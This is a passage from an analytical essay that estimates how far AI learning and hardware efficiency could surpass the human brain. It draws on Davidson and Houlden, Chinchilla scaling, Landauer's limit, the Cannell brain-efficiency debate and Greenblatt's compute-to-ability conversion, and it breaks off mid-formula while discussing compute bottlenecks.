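| Physical constraints | 3–100 | 0.5–2 | Brain signals are slow, and synapses learn only from local information |
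| Human variation | 3–10 | 0.5–1 | No person has all the best genes for learning |
| Learning algorithms | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 | Evolution searches blindly and often misses the best design |
| Coordination | 3–10 | 0.5–1 | People can share what they know only through language |

Because the factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add. The low ends add up to 4 and the high ends to 14. Davidson and Houlden reduced the top to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high to them and some of the factors may count the same gain twice.

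### Is the brain short of data?

The largest factor comes from the Chinchilla rule, named after a language model that DeepMind trained. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that a developer with a fixed amount of computation gets the best language model by training on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 1e14 synapses as parameters and assume that a person takes in one data point a second, or about 1e9 in thirty years. For 1e14 parameters, the rule would require 2e15 data points, which a person would need 63 million years to take in at that pace.

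Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for a model's prediction error:

error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and 1.69 is the irreducible error. With the brain's figures, the term for size is 0.007 and the term for data is 1.24, so nearly all the avoidable error comes from having too little data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, which is 6e23 here. The model that reaches the same error with the least compute would have about 250 million parameters and learn from about 8 billion tokens. Training it would take about 1.3e19 FLOP, or about 47,000 times less. Davidson and Houlden report a similar gain of 4.5 orders of magnitude, from a calculation by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu.

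Taken literally, this result can't be right. Developers have trained many models of about that size on more than that amount of text, and none is close to human ability. The formula describes transformers that predict text, and a brain evidently learns much more from each data point than they do. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain might follow a completely different rule, but they find it very plausible that the brain gets too little data, since no animal lives for thousands of years.

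The calculation also gives a downward gain, but the total is supposed to be an upward limit. If a developer used all 6e23 FLOP in the best way, the model's error would be 0.24 above the minimum, according to the formula. A brain of normal size would reach the same error by learning for about 12,000 years instead of thirty, which would take 400 times as much computation. By this measure, the formula gives an upward gain of only 400, compared with a downward gain of 47,000.

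The result also depends on what counts as a data point. The retina sends the brain very roughly 1e7 bits a second, or about 6e15 bits over thirty years of waking life. Counting each bit as a data point would give the brain about 60 per synapse, more than the rule requires, but that overcounts, because most of what the eye sees stays the same from one moment to the next. One data point a second is also just an assumption, and the largest of the seven factors depends on it.

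### Human and machine learning, in words

Language allows a more direct comparison. Suppose a person hears two hours of speech a day at 150 words a minute and reads for one hour at 240 words a minute. In thirty years they take in about 350 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, about 30,000 times as many. Even someone who read during every waking hour for thirty years would read about 2.5 billion words.

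People learn by seeing and acting as well as from words. But people blind from birth learn to speak and can become experts in most fields, which suggests that visual data explains little of the difference.

The difference in computation is much smaller. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, took about 4e25 FLOP to train, about 40 times the estimate for a brain over thirty years. The model used about 3e12 operations per word, and a person uses about 3e15 if we count everything the brain does. People may need so few words partly because they can use about a thousand times as much computation on each one.

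Human learning can therefore use data very efficiently and still waste computation. A machine with as much computation as a brain could use less of it on each word and read far more words than a person does, which is why Davidson and Houlden treat a person's small amount of experience as a disadvantage.

### Better lessons

The low end of the factor for relevance is 3, which assumes that an expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on focused learning in the field, while a machine could study for 24. The high end could be more than 10, since 10,000 hours of specialised study are only about a twenty-sixth of thirty years. However, some of the remaining time also helps people learn the field, since they must learn to speak before they can study it, and sleep helps them remember what they learn.

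The range for data quality is wider, from 3 to 300. Davidson and Houlden point out that people learn much faster from an outstanding teacher with carefully prepared material. They expect AI to produce even better lessons, including demonstrations by systems more skilled than any person.

There is some evidence that better data can bring large gains in AI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute, or about 33 times less. This reduction falls within Davidson and Houlden's range, but it excludes the compute used to train BERT, and DistilBERT didn't outperform BERT. A machine can learn from demonstrations of superhuman skill only after some other system has acquired that skill.

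### A better learner

Three physical constraints on the brain account for the fourth factor. Signals travel slowly between distant parts of the brain. The brain also can't reuse one set of connections in several places, which AI systems can do. An image classifier that learns to detect an edge can apply the same parameters to every part of a picture, while the brain needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. Finally, a synapse changes according to what happens near it, while a computer training an AI system can calculate how each parameter affected the final error and adjust all of them accordingly. Davidson and Houlden guess that removing these constraints would be worth a factor of 3 to 100. They note that computers have constraints too, such as the time it takes to fetch data from memory, and that evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together.

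For human variation, they imagine a person with all the best mutations for intelligence, who might gain more than 100 IQ points. Their rough calculation assumes that doubling the computation in human learning adds about 30 IQ points, so 100 points would take 3.3 doublings, or a factor of 10. If a doubling added only 15 points, the factor would be about 100. And because IQ is only a rank, 100 extra points have no clear meaning for someone who already outranked everybody.

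The factor for better learning algorithms covers improvements that evolution failed to find. As an example of evolution missing a better design, Davidson and Houlden cite a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up to end near where it started. They add that the human genome can hold only about 1e9 bits of instructions for building a brain, while a programmer could write a much more complicated learning algorithm or supply some knowledge directly. They estimate a factor of 3 to 30 but say it is hard to know, and none of these arguments leads to a particular number.

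Coordination differs from the other factors because it concerns teams. People have to put their thoughts into words, while copies of an AI could send one another the numbers inside their networks. This may make a group of AIs much more effective, but it wouldn't help a single machine with the computation of one brain. Without this factor, the sum is 3.5 to 13 orders of magnitude.

### Adding factors that overlap

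Multiplying the factors is correct only if each gain stays the same size when combined with the others. Better data could easily reduce the value of more data, just as a student with excellent textbooks needs fewer of them. Gundlach and colleagues found such an overlap between improvements to language models. Multiplying the gains they measured separately predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold one.

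In orders of magnitude, the combined gain was about two thirds of the prediction. If Davidson and Houlden's factors overlapped as much, their range of 4 to 14 would become about 2.7 to 9.4. The top would be close to the 10 they chose, but the bottom would fall below the 4 they kept. Their factors are very different from the ones Gundlach and colleagues tested, so the true overlap could be larger or smaller.

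Adding the ends of the ranges also assumes that every factor is at its lowest or highest value at the same time. If the factors instead vary independently, and every value in each range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the total would fall between about 7 and 11 orders of magnitude roughly 90% of the time, before any reduction for overlap. But the factors may well rise and fall together, since all seven estimates come from people with similar views about how efficient the brain is.

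The choice of 10 is partly an accident of how the paper was revised. The first version of Davidson and Houlden's paper gave the sum of the high ends as 12. In the online discussion, a reader added them up and got 14. Davidson corrected the sum but left the top of the range at 10. The reduction for overlap and implausibility therefore grew from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000 without any new argument for it.

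### Where the ranges come from

Another reader asked why better learning algorithms should give a gain of 3x to 30x rather than "300x, or 3 million". The reader argued that known physical limits hardly constrain the answer, and worried that a 40-page paper with a computer simulation would make guesses look like evidence.

Davidson replied that he had interviewed people about possible improvements over the brain, asked them to guess the size of each, and had others review the results. He said the factor for learning algorithms was essentially a catch-all for other possible improvements and was especially ungrounded. He agreed that the total should have a much wider range than the simulation used.

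He argued that the estimate did contain some evidence. Readers can see roughly where some of the numbers come from, such as those for relevance and human variation, and the interviews could have turned up no large improvements. This reasonably supports the claim that there is some room for improvement over human learning. It doesn't justify an upper limit, because a list of improvements that people have thought of can't show how much they have missed.

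The list can also be too optimistic. One participant in the discussion pointed out that much recent progress came from training on existing text, such as books and the internet, and asked where AI researchers would find more. Davidson agreed that neglecting data was one of the biggest weaknesses of his model. He thought AI systems would have to create new data themselves, for example by attempting tasks and recording what worked. He added that internet text is badly suited to teaching many practical skills, so a well-designed curriculum might do much better.

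If creating the data takes a lot of computation, a fair comparison at equal computation has to count that too. A system that learned with 1e24 FLOP from lessons that took 1e28 FLOP to prepare would not in every sense be a better learner than a person. But a school textbook also contains the results of centuries of work by other brains, and the 1e24 FLOP for a person does not include that work.

### The distance AI has to cover first

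The range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude starts from human learning. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, AI still learns much less efficiently than people when it first becomes able to automate AI research. They assume that such a system takes 1e28 FLOP to train and that each operation it performs after training is as useful as one in an expert's brain. Under these assumptions, it would need 10,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the same job. Because the computation used in training and by the brain are both uncertain, they put this gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

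Adding the gap to the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude above human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. This total is how far AI software could improve from this starting point. It overstates how far AI could exceed people because it includes the improvement needed to match them. The total depends on the estimate for the brain. If thirty years of human learning took 1e26 FLOP instead of 1e24 and the seven factors stayed the same, the AI would be two orders of magnitude closer to both people and the limit.

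Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits* (2025), a related research note, gives a figure of 12 orders of magnitude. It assumes a later model, trained with 1e29 FLOP, that starts 5 orders behind human learning. Adding Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 orders gives a range of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. Catching up with people accounts for 5 of those 12 orders.

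### How fast software has improved

Davidson and Houlden say one reason to doubt their estimate is that nobody has seen a gain this large. They cite Epoch AI's measurement that the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by about two orders of magnitude in three years, and report that Epoch found no gains much larger than that over any period.

A reader objected that this is a downward gain, which is little evidence of an upward limit, and Davidson agreed that it weakened his argument. An upward measurement would compare an old model with the best one developers can now train using the same amount of computation. In Epoch AI's example, gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Epoch converts this into an improvement of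 2 to 5 times a year, or between 32 and about 3,000 times over five years.

The same reader mentioned that the cost of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, but conceded that the example was cherry-picked. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced. The brain is much harder to improve on, so past gains in a young technology may be a poor guide to gains beyond the brain.

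Estimates of the yearly rate of improvement vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least training compute so far. The median line showed the compute requirement falling 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by judgement gave about 60-fold. The post forecast an improvement of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

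Readers replied that newer models are more likely to have training aimed at the benchmarks, or to have seen the questions, which would exaggerate the improvement. Epoch AI, which reviewed many such estimates, found a range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess is about 10 times, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Here is how long the estimated room for improvement would last if the rate stayed constant:

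| Improvement per year | 4 to 10 orders above human learning | 12 orders in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 to 21 years | 25 years |
| 10-fold | 4 to 10 years | 12 years |
| 60-fold | 2 to 6 years | 7 years |

Davidson and Houlden equate their 6 to 16 orders of magnitude with 6 to 16 years of progress because they use the combined rate for chips and software, about tenfold a year. At the rate for software alone, about threefold a year, the same progress would take roughly twice as long.

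The 60-fold rate can't continue for seven years in the direction the post measured, toward less computation for the same performance. A system that needs 1e29 FLOP today would need only 1e17 after 12 orders of magnitude of improvement, and an H100 chip performs that many operations in under two minutes. If the rate is right, these reductions must slow down long before then, and we don't know whether gains in performance from the same computation would continue.

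### Gains that need more computation

The progress that these studies attribute to better software may also have come largely from using more computation. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments to the training compute typical of notable models in 2023, and could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the old LSTM design. Switching to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and balancing model size and data better contributed another factor of 3.7. Together these make up 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and both grow as training runs get larger. Developers were increasing their training compute about fourfold a year, so they gained more from the same few ideas each year.

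The evidence has limits. The experiments used less than 1e18 FLOP, but the extrapolation goes to about 1e23, which Epoch AI calls heroic. Scale also can't easily explain why AI kept improving in 2025, when training compute grew little. Epoch's author suspects that better data was responsible.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the yearly rates overstate how quickly software would improve for a machine that never got more computation than a brain. Such a machine would have 1e24 FLOP for learning, enough to benefit from the gains transformers have already brought. But it could not keep gaining by scaling up, so every further order of magnitude would have to come from better data or a new idea. Testing new ideas may also require large computers. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest past advances took a great deal of computation to develop and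 validate, and researchers couldn't simply discover them in small experiments and scale them up.

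## The brain and the physical limits of hardware

Hardware determines how many operations a machine gets from a given amount of energy, while what it achieves with each operation depends on software. Hardware efficiency is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) per joule, and a watt is one joule per second. Physics sets a limit on this efficiency that we can calculate. Some people argue that the brain is already close to this limit, which would leave machines less room to surpass it.

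### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must produce heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without checking which it held. The cell's two possible states become one. But under the laws of physics, two different situations never become exactly the same, so the motions of the surrounding atoms must retain some trace of the old value. This at least doubles the number of states the surroundings could be in.

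Physicists express the number of possible states as entropy, which is k times the natural logarithm of that number. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, so doubling the number of states adds k ln 2. Temperature is the exchange rate between entropy and energy, as the physicist Jess Riedel explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*. To add entropy to surroundings at temperature T, a computer must release T times that amount as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum for one bit is

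kT ln 2 = 1.38e-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9e-21 joules

One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5e20 bits. In 2012, physicists first measured the heat released by erasing a bit, by trapping a tiny bead with a laser and tracking it as it flipped between two positions (Johnston, 2012, *Wiping data will cost you energy*).

In a March 2025 research note, Forethought rounds the limit to 3e20 erasures per joule and converts it into FLOP. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and produces one, so it loses at least 8 bits. To allow for intermediate steps, Forethought assumes ten erasures per FLOP, which gives a limit of 3e19 FLOP per joule. It estimates that current chips perform about 1e13 FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit.

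Ten erasures per FLOP is optimistic for today's circuits. Carlsmith's study for Open Philanthropy uses a figure of about 500 erasures for an 8-bit multiplication. With that figure, the limit falls to 6e17 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for 4.8 orders of magnitude of improvement. Forethought also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the current type of chip could improve only about 200-fold, or 2.3 orders of magnitude.

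Reversible computing could use less energy than Landauer's limit by avoiding erasure. An ordinary computer that adds 3 and 4 may keep only the 7, which could also have come from 2 and 5. A reversible computer would keep the 3 as well, so that it could recover the 4. After copying out the final answer, it would run the calculation backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. Riedel says that this makes large calculations about two or three times slower at worst. But reversible computing saves little energy as long as chips lose thousands of times kT per operation for other reasons.

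Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, knew of no fundamental limit on how fast a reversible computer could run for a given energy loss, but thought there might be one. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020*, he estimated that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing. He expected that the transition to reversible computing could take decades even after researchers solved the basic problems.

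### Where the brain falls

The brain uses about 20 watts. At the central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, that is 5e13 FLOP per joule, five times Forethought's figure for current chips. The result changes a great deal over Carlsmith's range:

| Estimate for the brain | FLOP per joule | Compared with a chip at 1e13 | Orders of magnitude below 3e19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s | 5e11 | 20 times worse | 7.8 |
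| 1e15 FLOP/s | 5e13 | 5 times better | 5.8 |
| 1e17 FLOP/s | 5e15 | 500 times better | 3.8 |

We therefore don't know whether chips are already more energy-efficient than the brain, but even at the high estimate, the brain is thousands of times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows. Riedel also thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes near the limit. Much of its energy goes into keeping cells alive, and some biological systems use billions of molecules to transmit roughly five bits.

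### The case for an efficient brain

*Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional machine can be with the same power, size and experience. Cannell estimates the energy a machine would need to multiply signals and move them, the two jobs that he thinks use most of the energy, and takes this as his limit instead of kT ln 2.

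A synapse in effect multiplies each incoming spike by the strength of the connection. Cannell assumes that the more precise synapses do this with 8-bit precision, or 256 distinguishable levels. A signal made of N charged particles fluctuates by about √N, so 256 levels require about 256², or 65,536, particles. If each particle needs 0.1 electronvolts (eV) to stand out from the thermal noise, one multiplication takes about 6,500 eV, or 1e-15 joules. The brain would need 0.1 to 1 watt for 1e14 to 1e15 multiplications a second.

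For the wiring, Cannell estimates that a reliable signal loses about 1e-19 joules for every nanometre it travels. His figures imply about a million kilometres of nerve fibre, or 1e18 nanometres, carrying 10 bits a second:

1e18 nm × 10 bits/s × 1e-19 J = 1 watt

Cannell allows the brain 10 watts rather than 20, so on his estimates it uses no more than about ten times the minimum.

Cannell also argues that the brain's slowness saves energy. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips run at about a billion cycles a second, but a brain running at that speed would need 10 megawatts. Chips also waste energy by storing data away from where they use it. Cannell calculates that reading the strengths of all the brain's synapses from memory 3 centimetres away would take about 3,000 joules, so doing this 100 times a second would require 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this by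 storing each strength in the synapse that uses it.

Cannell's result differs from the table because the two use different limits. At 1e15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, the brain spends 2e-14 joules per operation, about 20 times Cannell's minimum for a multiplication. That minimum is about 30,000 times the Landauer limit for ten erasures. The brain therefore uses about 600,000 times the Landauer limit, which is the 5.8 orders of magnitude in the table. The dispute is mostly about whether a practical machine could eliminate that factor of 30,000.

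### Reliability, wires and temperature

Part of that factor comes from reliability. A bit held in place by only kT ln 2, about 0.02 eV, would flip at random almost half the time. Cannell argues that reliable digital operations need about 1 eV each, or 40 times kT. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) replies that a machine needs this energy to hold the bit but could recover most of it when erasing, releasing only kT ln 2 as heat.

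Frank, whose work both sides cite, commented on *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, a later post by DaemonicSigil. He said that more complicated ways of erasing a bit could in theory get closer to kT ln 2, but that they generally take longer and their control equipment may use substantial energy. Therefore, 40 times kT is a reasonable figure for ordinary chips but not a law of physics.

The assumed precision matters even more, because the number of particles grows with the square of the number of levels. Cannell cites measurements that put average synaptic precision at around 5 bits, or 32 levels. This would take about 1,000 particles instead of 65,536, and the minimum energy would be 64 times lower. But Cannell argues that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy, so using the average precision underestimates the total. DaemonicSigil adds that nothing in physics requires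 a machine to multiply with analogue signals. Even at 1 eV per bit, a digital multiplier that erases 500 bits would use only 500 eV, although this leaves out the energy used by the wires between its parts.

The wires are the weakest part of Cannell's case as a claim about physics, because moving a bit has no minimum energy cost. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance for free. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Byrnes, 2023), Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, explains why real chips lose so much. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7. Chips use the higher voltage for both, and the loss grows with the square of the voltage:

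(500 / 0.7)² ≈ 500,000

Byrnes rounds this to six orders of magnitude. To save that energy, engineers would have to put a tiny voltage converter at every transistor or invent a switch that works at very low voltage. He considers this "very hard but not impossible" and doesn't expect it soon.

A reader impressed by Cannell's post offered a prize for checking it. One of the winning entries, reproduced in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), checked his figure for wires against a real coaxial cable 100 metres long. If 1 watt of signal goes in, 0.094 watts come out and the rest becomes heat. In theory the cable can carry 160 billion bits a second, so it loses less than 0.06 femtojoules (0.06e-15 joules) per bit per millimetre. Cannell's lower bound was about 10 femtojoules. The cable is far too thick for a chip, but it shows that his bound doesn't hold for wires in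 general. The organiser chose four winners for the substance of their arguments, not for being right. He became "much more skeptical" of Cannell's view.

Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which erase bits and lose the energy of their signals, and agreed to say so more carefully. The two sides disagree about what engineers might build later, but differ little about the near future. Cannell thought the graphics chips of 2021 were a factor of 10 to 100 from their practical limits, which is close to the 200-fold improvement that Forethought cites.

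Cannell calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, using the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it lost heat only by radiation. Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that a flowing liquid can carry heat from a small machine to a large radiator, much as blood carries it from the brain to the skin. A machine using that much power can therefore be smaller than his calculation suggests.

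Running a computer colder also lowers Landauer's limit, which is proportional to temperature. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is about a quarter of what it is at 300 kelvin. But even an ideal refrigerator would use 2.9 joules to move each joule of heat to a room at 300 kelvin, which exactly cancels the saving. Cooling could still help by allowing superconducting wires, which carry signals with almost no loss. Cannell thinks these wires will remain impractical for the foreseeable future, but DaemonicSigil sees no good reason to rule them out.

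### Efficient hardware can run poor algorithms

Even if Cannell is right that no practical machine can do many more operations per joule than the brain, that would not limit what a machine could achieve with those operations. A person's brain uses 1,200 joules if it takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, while a pocket calculator does it almost instantly on the power from a small solar cell. Each of the brain's operations might use nearly the least energy possible, but almost none of them are needed to get the answer.

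Cannell accepts this for multiplying large numbers, and he explicitly excludes from his post the methods people learn, such as how to do physics or invest money. But he argues that the brain's basic circuits are efficient. People recognise objects in a tenth of a second to a second, and each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain needs only about a dozen to a hundred successive steps. He thinks this is close to the minimum, and that other parts of the cortex learn the same way as the visual part.

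However, a method with few successive steps may need many operations in total. One commenter compared this to calculating a sine. A program that must answer in two clock cycles needs an enormous table of stored results, while one with 200 cycles can use a short formula and almost no memory. Neurons are too slow for a method that takes a thousand steps in a row, so evolution could not have used such a method even if it required far fewer operations. A machine with the same amount of computation but faster parts could use it. Cannell calls his argument about software "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware.

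Energy may not be what limits AI in practice. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Byrnes noted that a machine as capable as a person could use a thousand times the brain's power and its electricity would still cost less per hour than the minimum wage. That much power is about 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Adding hardware to software

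Forethought adds the possible gains in hardware to its estimate of 12 orders of magnitude for software:

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chips, up to about Landauer's limit | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, using solar energy on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | 9 more | 32 |

The figure for solar energy on Earth assumes that AI chips, which used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, could increase their share a hundredfold. Solar power could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. Multiplying these two factors gives 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which the note rounds down. Capturing all the Sun's output would multiply the total by another billion.

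Only the 12 orders of magnitude for software concern equal computation, and AI needs 5 of those to catch up with people. At 3e19 FLOP per joule, a 20-watt machine would perform 6e20 FLOP/s, the same as 600,000 brains, but that gain would come entirely from hardware.

A comparison at equal energy, rather than equal computation, would favour machines much more. It would add the 5.8 orders of magnitude between the brain and Landauer's limit to the 4 to 10 that Davidson and Houlden estimate for learning, for a total of about 10 to 16. If the brain performs 1e17 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, the gap between the brain and the limit falls to 3.8 orders of magnitude.

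## AI research, and what more effective compute buys

Davidson and Houlden estimate that the best possible learner would be 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than a person, but this doesn't determine how much better it would be at a job. For their scenario of 30 million AI researchers, they use rough figures from Ryan Greenblatt, who explains how he converts effective compute into performance in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. He starts from an AI that already matches the top people in a profession.

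### Greenblatt's conversion

Greenblatt estimates that with each tenfold increase in effective compute, a developer could run three times as many copies of the AI, each 1.25 times as fast and also better at its work. He expects the AI's rank within the profession to improve 20-fold, for example from 2,000th place to 100th. He also expresses this improvement as a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations (SD) of ability among the profession's members, with "huge error bars".

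Copies, speed and rank multiply with each tenfold increase, while SDs add. A millionfold increase, or six orders of magnitude, therefore gives

copies: 3⁶ = 729 times as many  
speed: 1.25⁶ = 3.8 times as fast  
rank: 20⁶ = 64 million times better, or nearly eight orders of magnitude  
ability: 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 SD

Greenblatt expects about this much progress in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. A developer could choose a different mix, such as fewer but more capable copies. Greenblatt includes extra copies partly because some work benefits more from additional workers than from smarter ones.

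The conversion also explains why each later AI in Davidson and Houlden's scenario surpasses the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. With the median employee ranked 1,000th, that gap is three orders of magnitude in rank, and the AI's lead over the top expert, at eight orders of magnitude, is 2.7 times as large. Greenblatt puts the gap at about 3 SD, and the AI's lead of 7.2 SD is 2.4 times that.

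### Where the figure of 1.2 comes from

Greenblatt first looks at exams with known human scores. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SD on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and by 1.9 SD on a school calculus exam. On three admissions tests for law and graduate schools, the gains were between 1.0 and 1.4 SD, and the average across all five exams was 1.2 SD. He thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, which implies a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 SD per tenfold increase.

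Greenblatt found a similar pattern in OpenAI's reasoning models. Scores in programming contests and a mathematics competition rose by about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, but Greenblatt had to guess the compute ratio between o1-preview and o1.

Data on human brain size suggest a much larger gain. People whose brains are 1 SD larger, or about 12 per cent, have IQs about 0.3 SD higher on average. Twenty such increases would make a brain roughly ten times as large and add 6 SD to IQ. The correlation of 0.24 that Pietschnig and colleagues found would give a little under 5 SD. If a larger brain also needed proportionally more experience, one ten times as large would take a hundred times as much computation to train, and the gain per tenfold increase in computation would halve. These estimates extrapolate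 from small differences between people to a brain far larger than anyone's, and Greenblatt notes that ageing and harmful mutations may shrink brains and also lower IQ in other ways.

His last example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. He counts this as a gain of 1.9 SD for less than three times the computation, or about 4 SD per tenfold increase. But he warns that comparing two moments in the same run can make progress look too fast, and a larger version of the program seems to have needed more computation to reach the same levels.

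The estimates therefore range from about 1 to 6 SD. Greenblatt favors the low end because he gives most weight to the recent history of AI. None of this evidence measures research ability, and an SD among people who take a school exam may differ greatly from one among professional scientists.

### Rank and SD beyond the best human

Rank and SD roughly agree for good professionals but diverge for the very best. If ability in a profession of two million people follows a normal distribution, each extra SD improves a person's rank by a larger factor than the last:

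| SD above the median | Rank | Improvement over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | |
| 1 | 317,000 | 3 times |
| 2 | 45,500 | 7 times |
| 3 | 2,700 | 17 times |
| 4 | 63 | 43 times |
| 5 | Best of about 2 Earths | 110 times |
| 6 | Best of about 500 Earths | 290 times |
| 7 | Best of about 400,000 Earths | 770 times |

Someone who is already the best in the world can only improve in rank if they are compared with a larger, imaginary population, such as that of several Earths. A gain of 1.2 SD improves rank about 20-fold for someone who starts 1.5 SD above the median, but by a far larger factor for someone who starts 5 SD above it.

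The difference becomes enormous after a millionfold increase in effective compute. Greenblatt imagines an AI that starts slightly below the best human and ends about 11 SD above the median. In a normal distribution, it would match the best person from more than 10²¹ Earths. On the rank scale, it would only match the best person from about one to ten million Earths.

Greenblatt thinks the rank scale fits better near the top of the human range but is too pessimistic beyond it, and he uses Go as his example. He estimates that the best Go program we could now train with 1e25 FLOP would be 3 to 8 orders of magnitude past the point where programs first beat the best human, and he believes it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. The rank scale predicts that a program would match the best player from 8,000 Earths after three orders of magnitude, and the best from 26 billion Earths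 after eight. His example is therefore strong evidence against the rank scale only if the true distance is well below eight orders of magnitude.

He also expects human variation to stop at around 7 to 9 SD above the median because the brain has physical limits, so no real person could be at 11 SD, however many people we searched. Like an IQ of 300, 11 SD extends the scale beyond the population that defines it.

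### The two estimates combined

The table applies Greenblatt's conversion to Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude above human learning. Neither source published these results, which come from simple arithmetic on two sets of guesses.

| | 4 orders | 10 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in ability | 4.8 SD | 12 SD |
| Copies | 81 | 59,000 |
| Speed of each copy | 2.4 times | 9.3 times |
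| Copies × speed | 198 | 550,000 |

On these figures, a machine with as much computation as one brain could do as much thinking as 200 to 550,000 people, and each copy would be about 5 to 12 SD better than the person used for comparison. The choice of that person matters a great deal at the low end. A gain of 4.8 SD over the median member of a profession of two million only brings the machine to about the level of the best human, while the same gain over the best human takes it far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

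The calculation is sensitive to errors in either estimate. If a tenfold increase is worth 1 to 6 SD instead of 1.2, the gain in ability becomes 4 to 60 SD. The two estimates are also poorly matched, because the range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude is Davidson and Houlden's upward limit, while running 59,000 copies depends on the downward limit, which could be much closer.

The top of the range looks especially doubtful when we divide the hardware's computation by the number of people it would match. If a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s did the thinking of 550,000 people, it would have about 1.8e9 FLOP/s for each person. An efficient image classifier needs about five times as much to recognise pictures at the pace of human vision. A researcher might manage without seeing, but would still have to fit language, memory and scientific judgement into the 1.8e9 FLOP/s.

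### When experiments limit progress

Even a large gain in ability may produce only a small gain in results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as the "marginal returns to intelligence". The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei argued that when intelligence is abundant, the other inputs it needs, such as data and time for experiments, become the limit. He still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

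Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the same point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: the parts of a process that haven't become faster limit its overall speed. If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, making everything else instantaneous speeds the project up only fivefold. Anthropic ran into this limit when its AI model, Claude, began to produce more code than employees could easily review.

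In AI research, the scarce input is often the computation for experiments, because researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Tom Davidson analyses this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) using a standard economic formula, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

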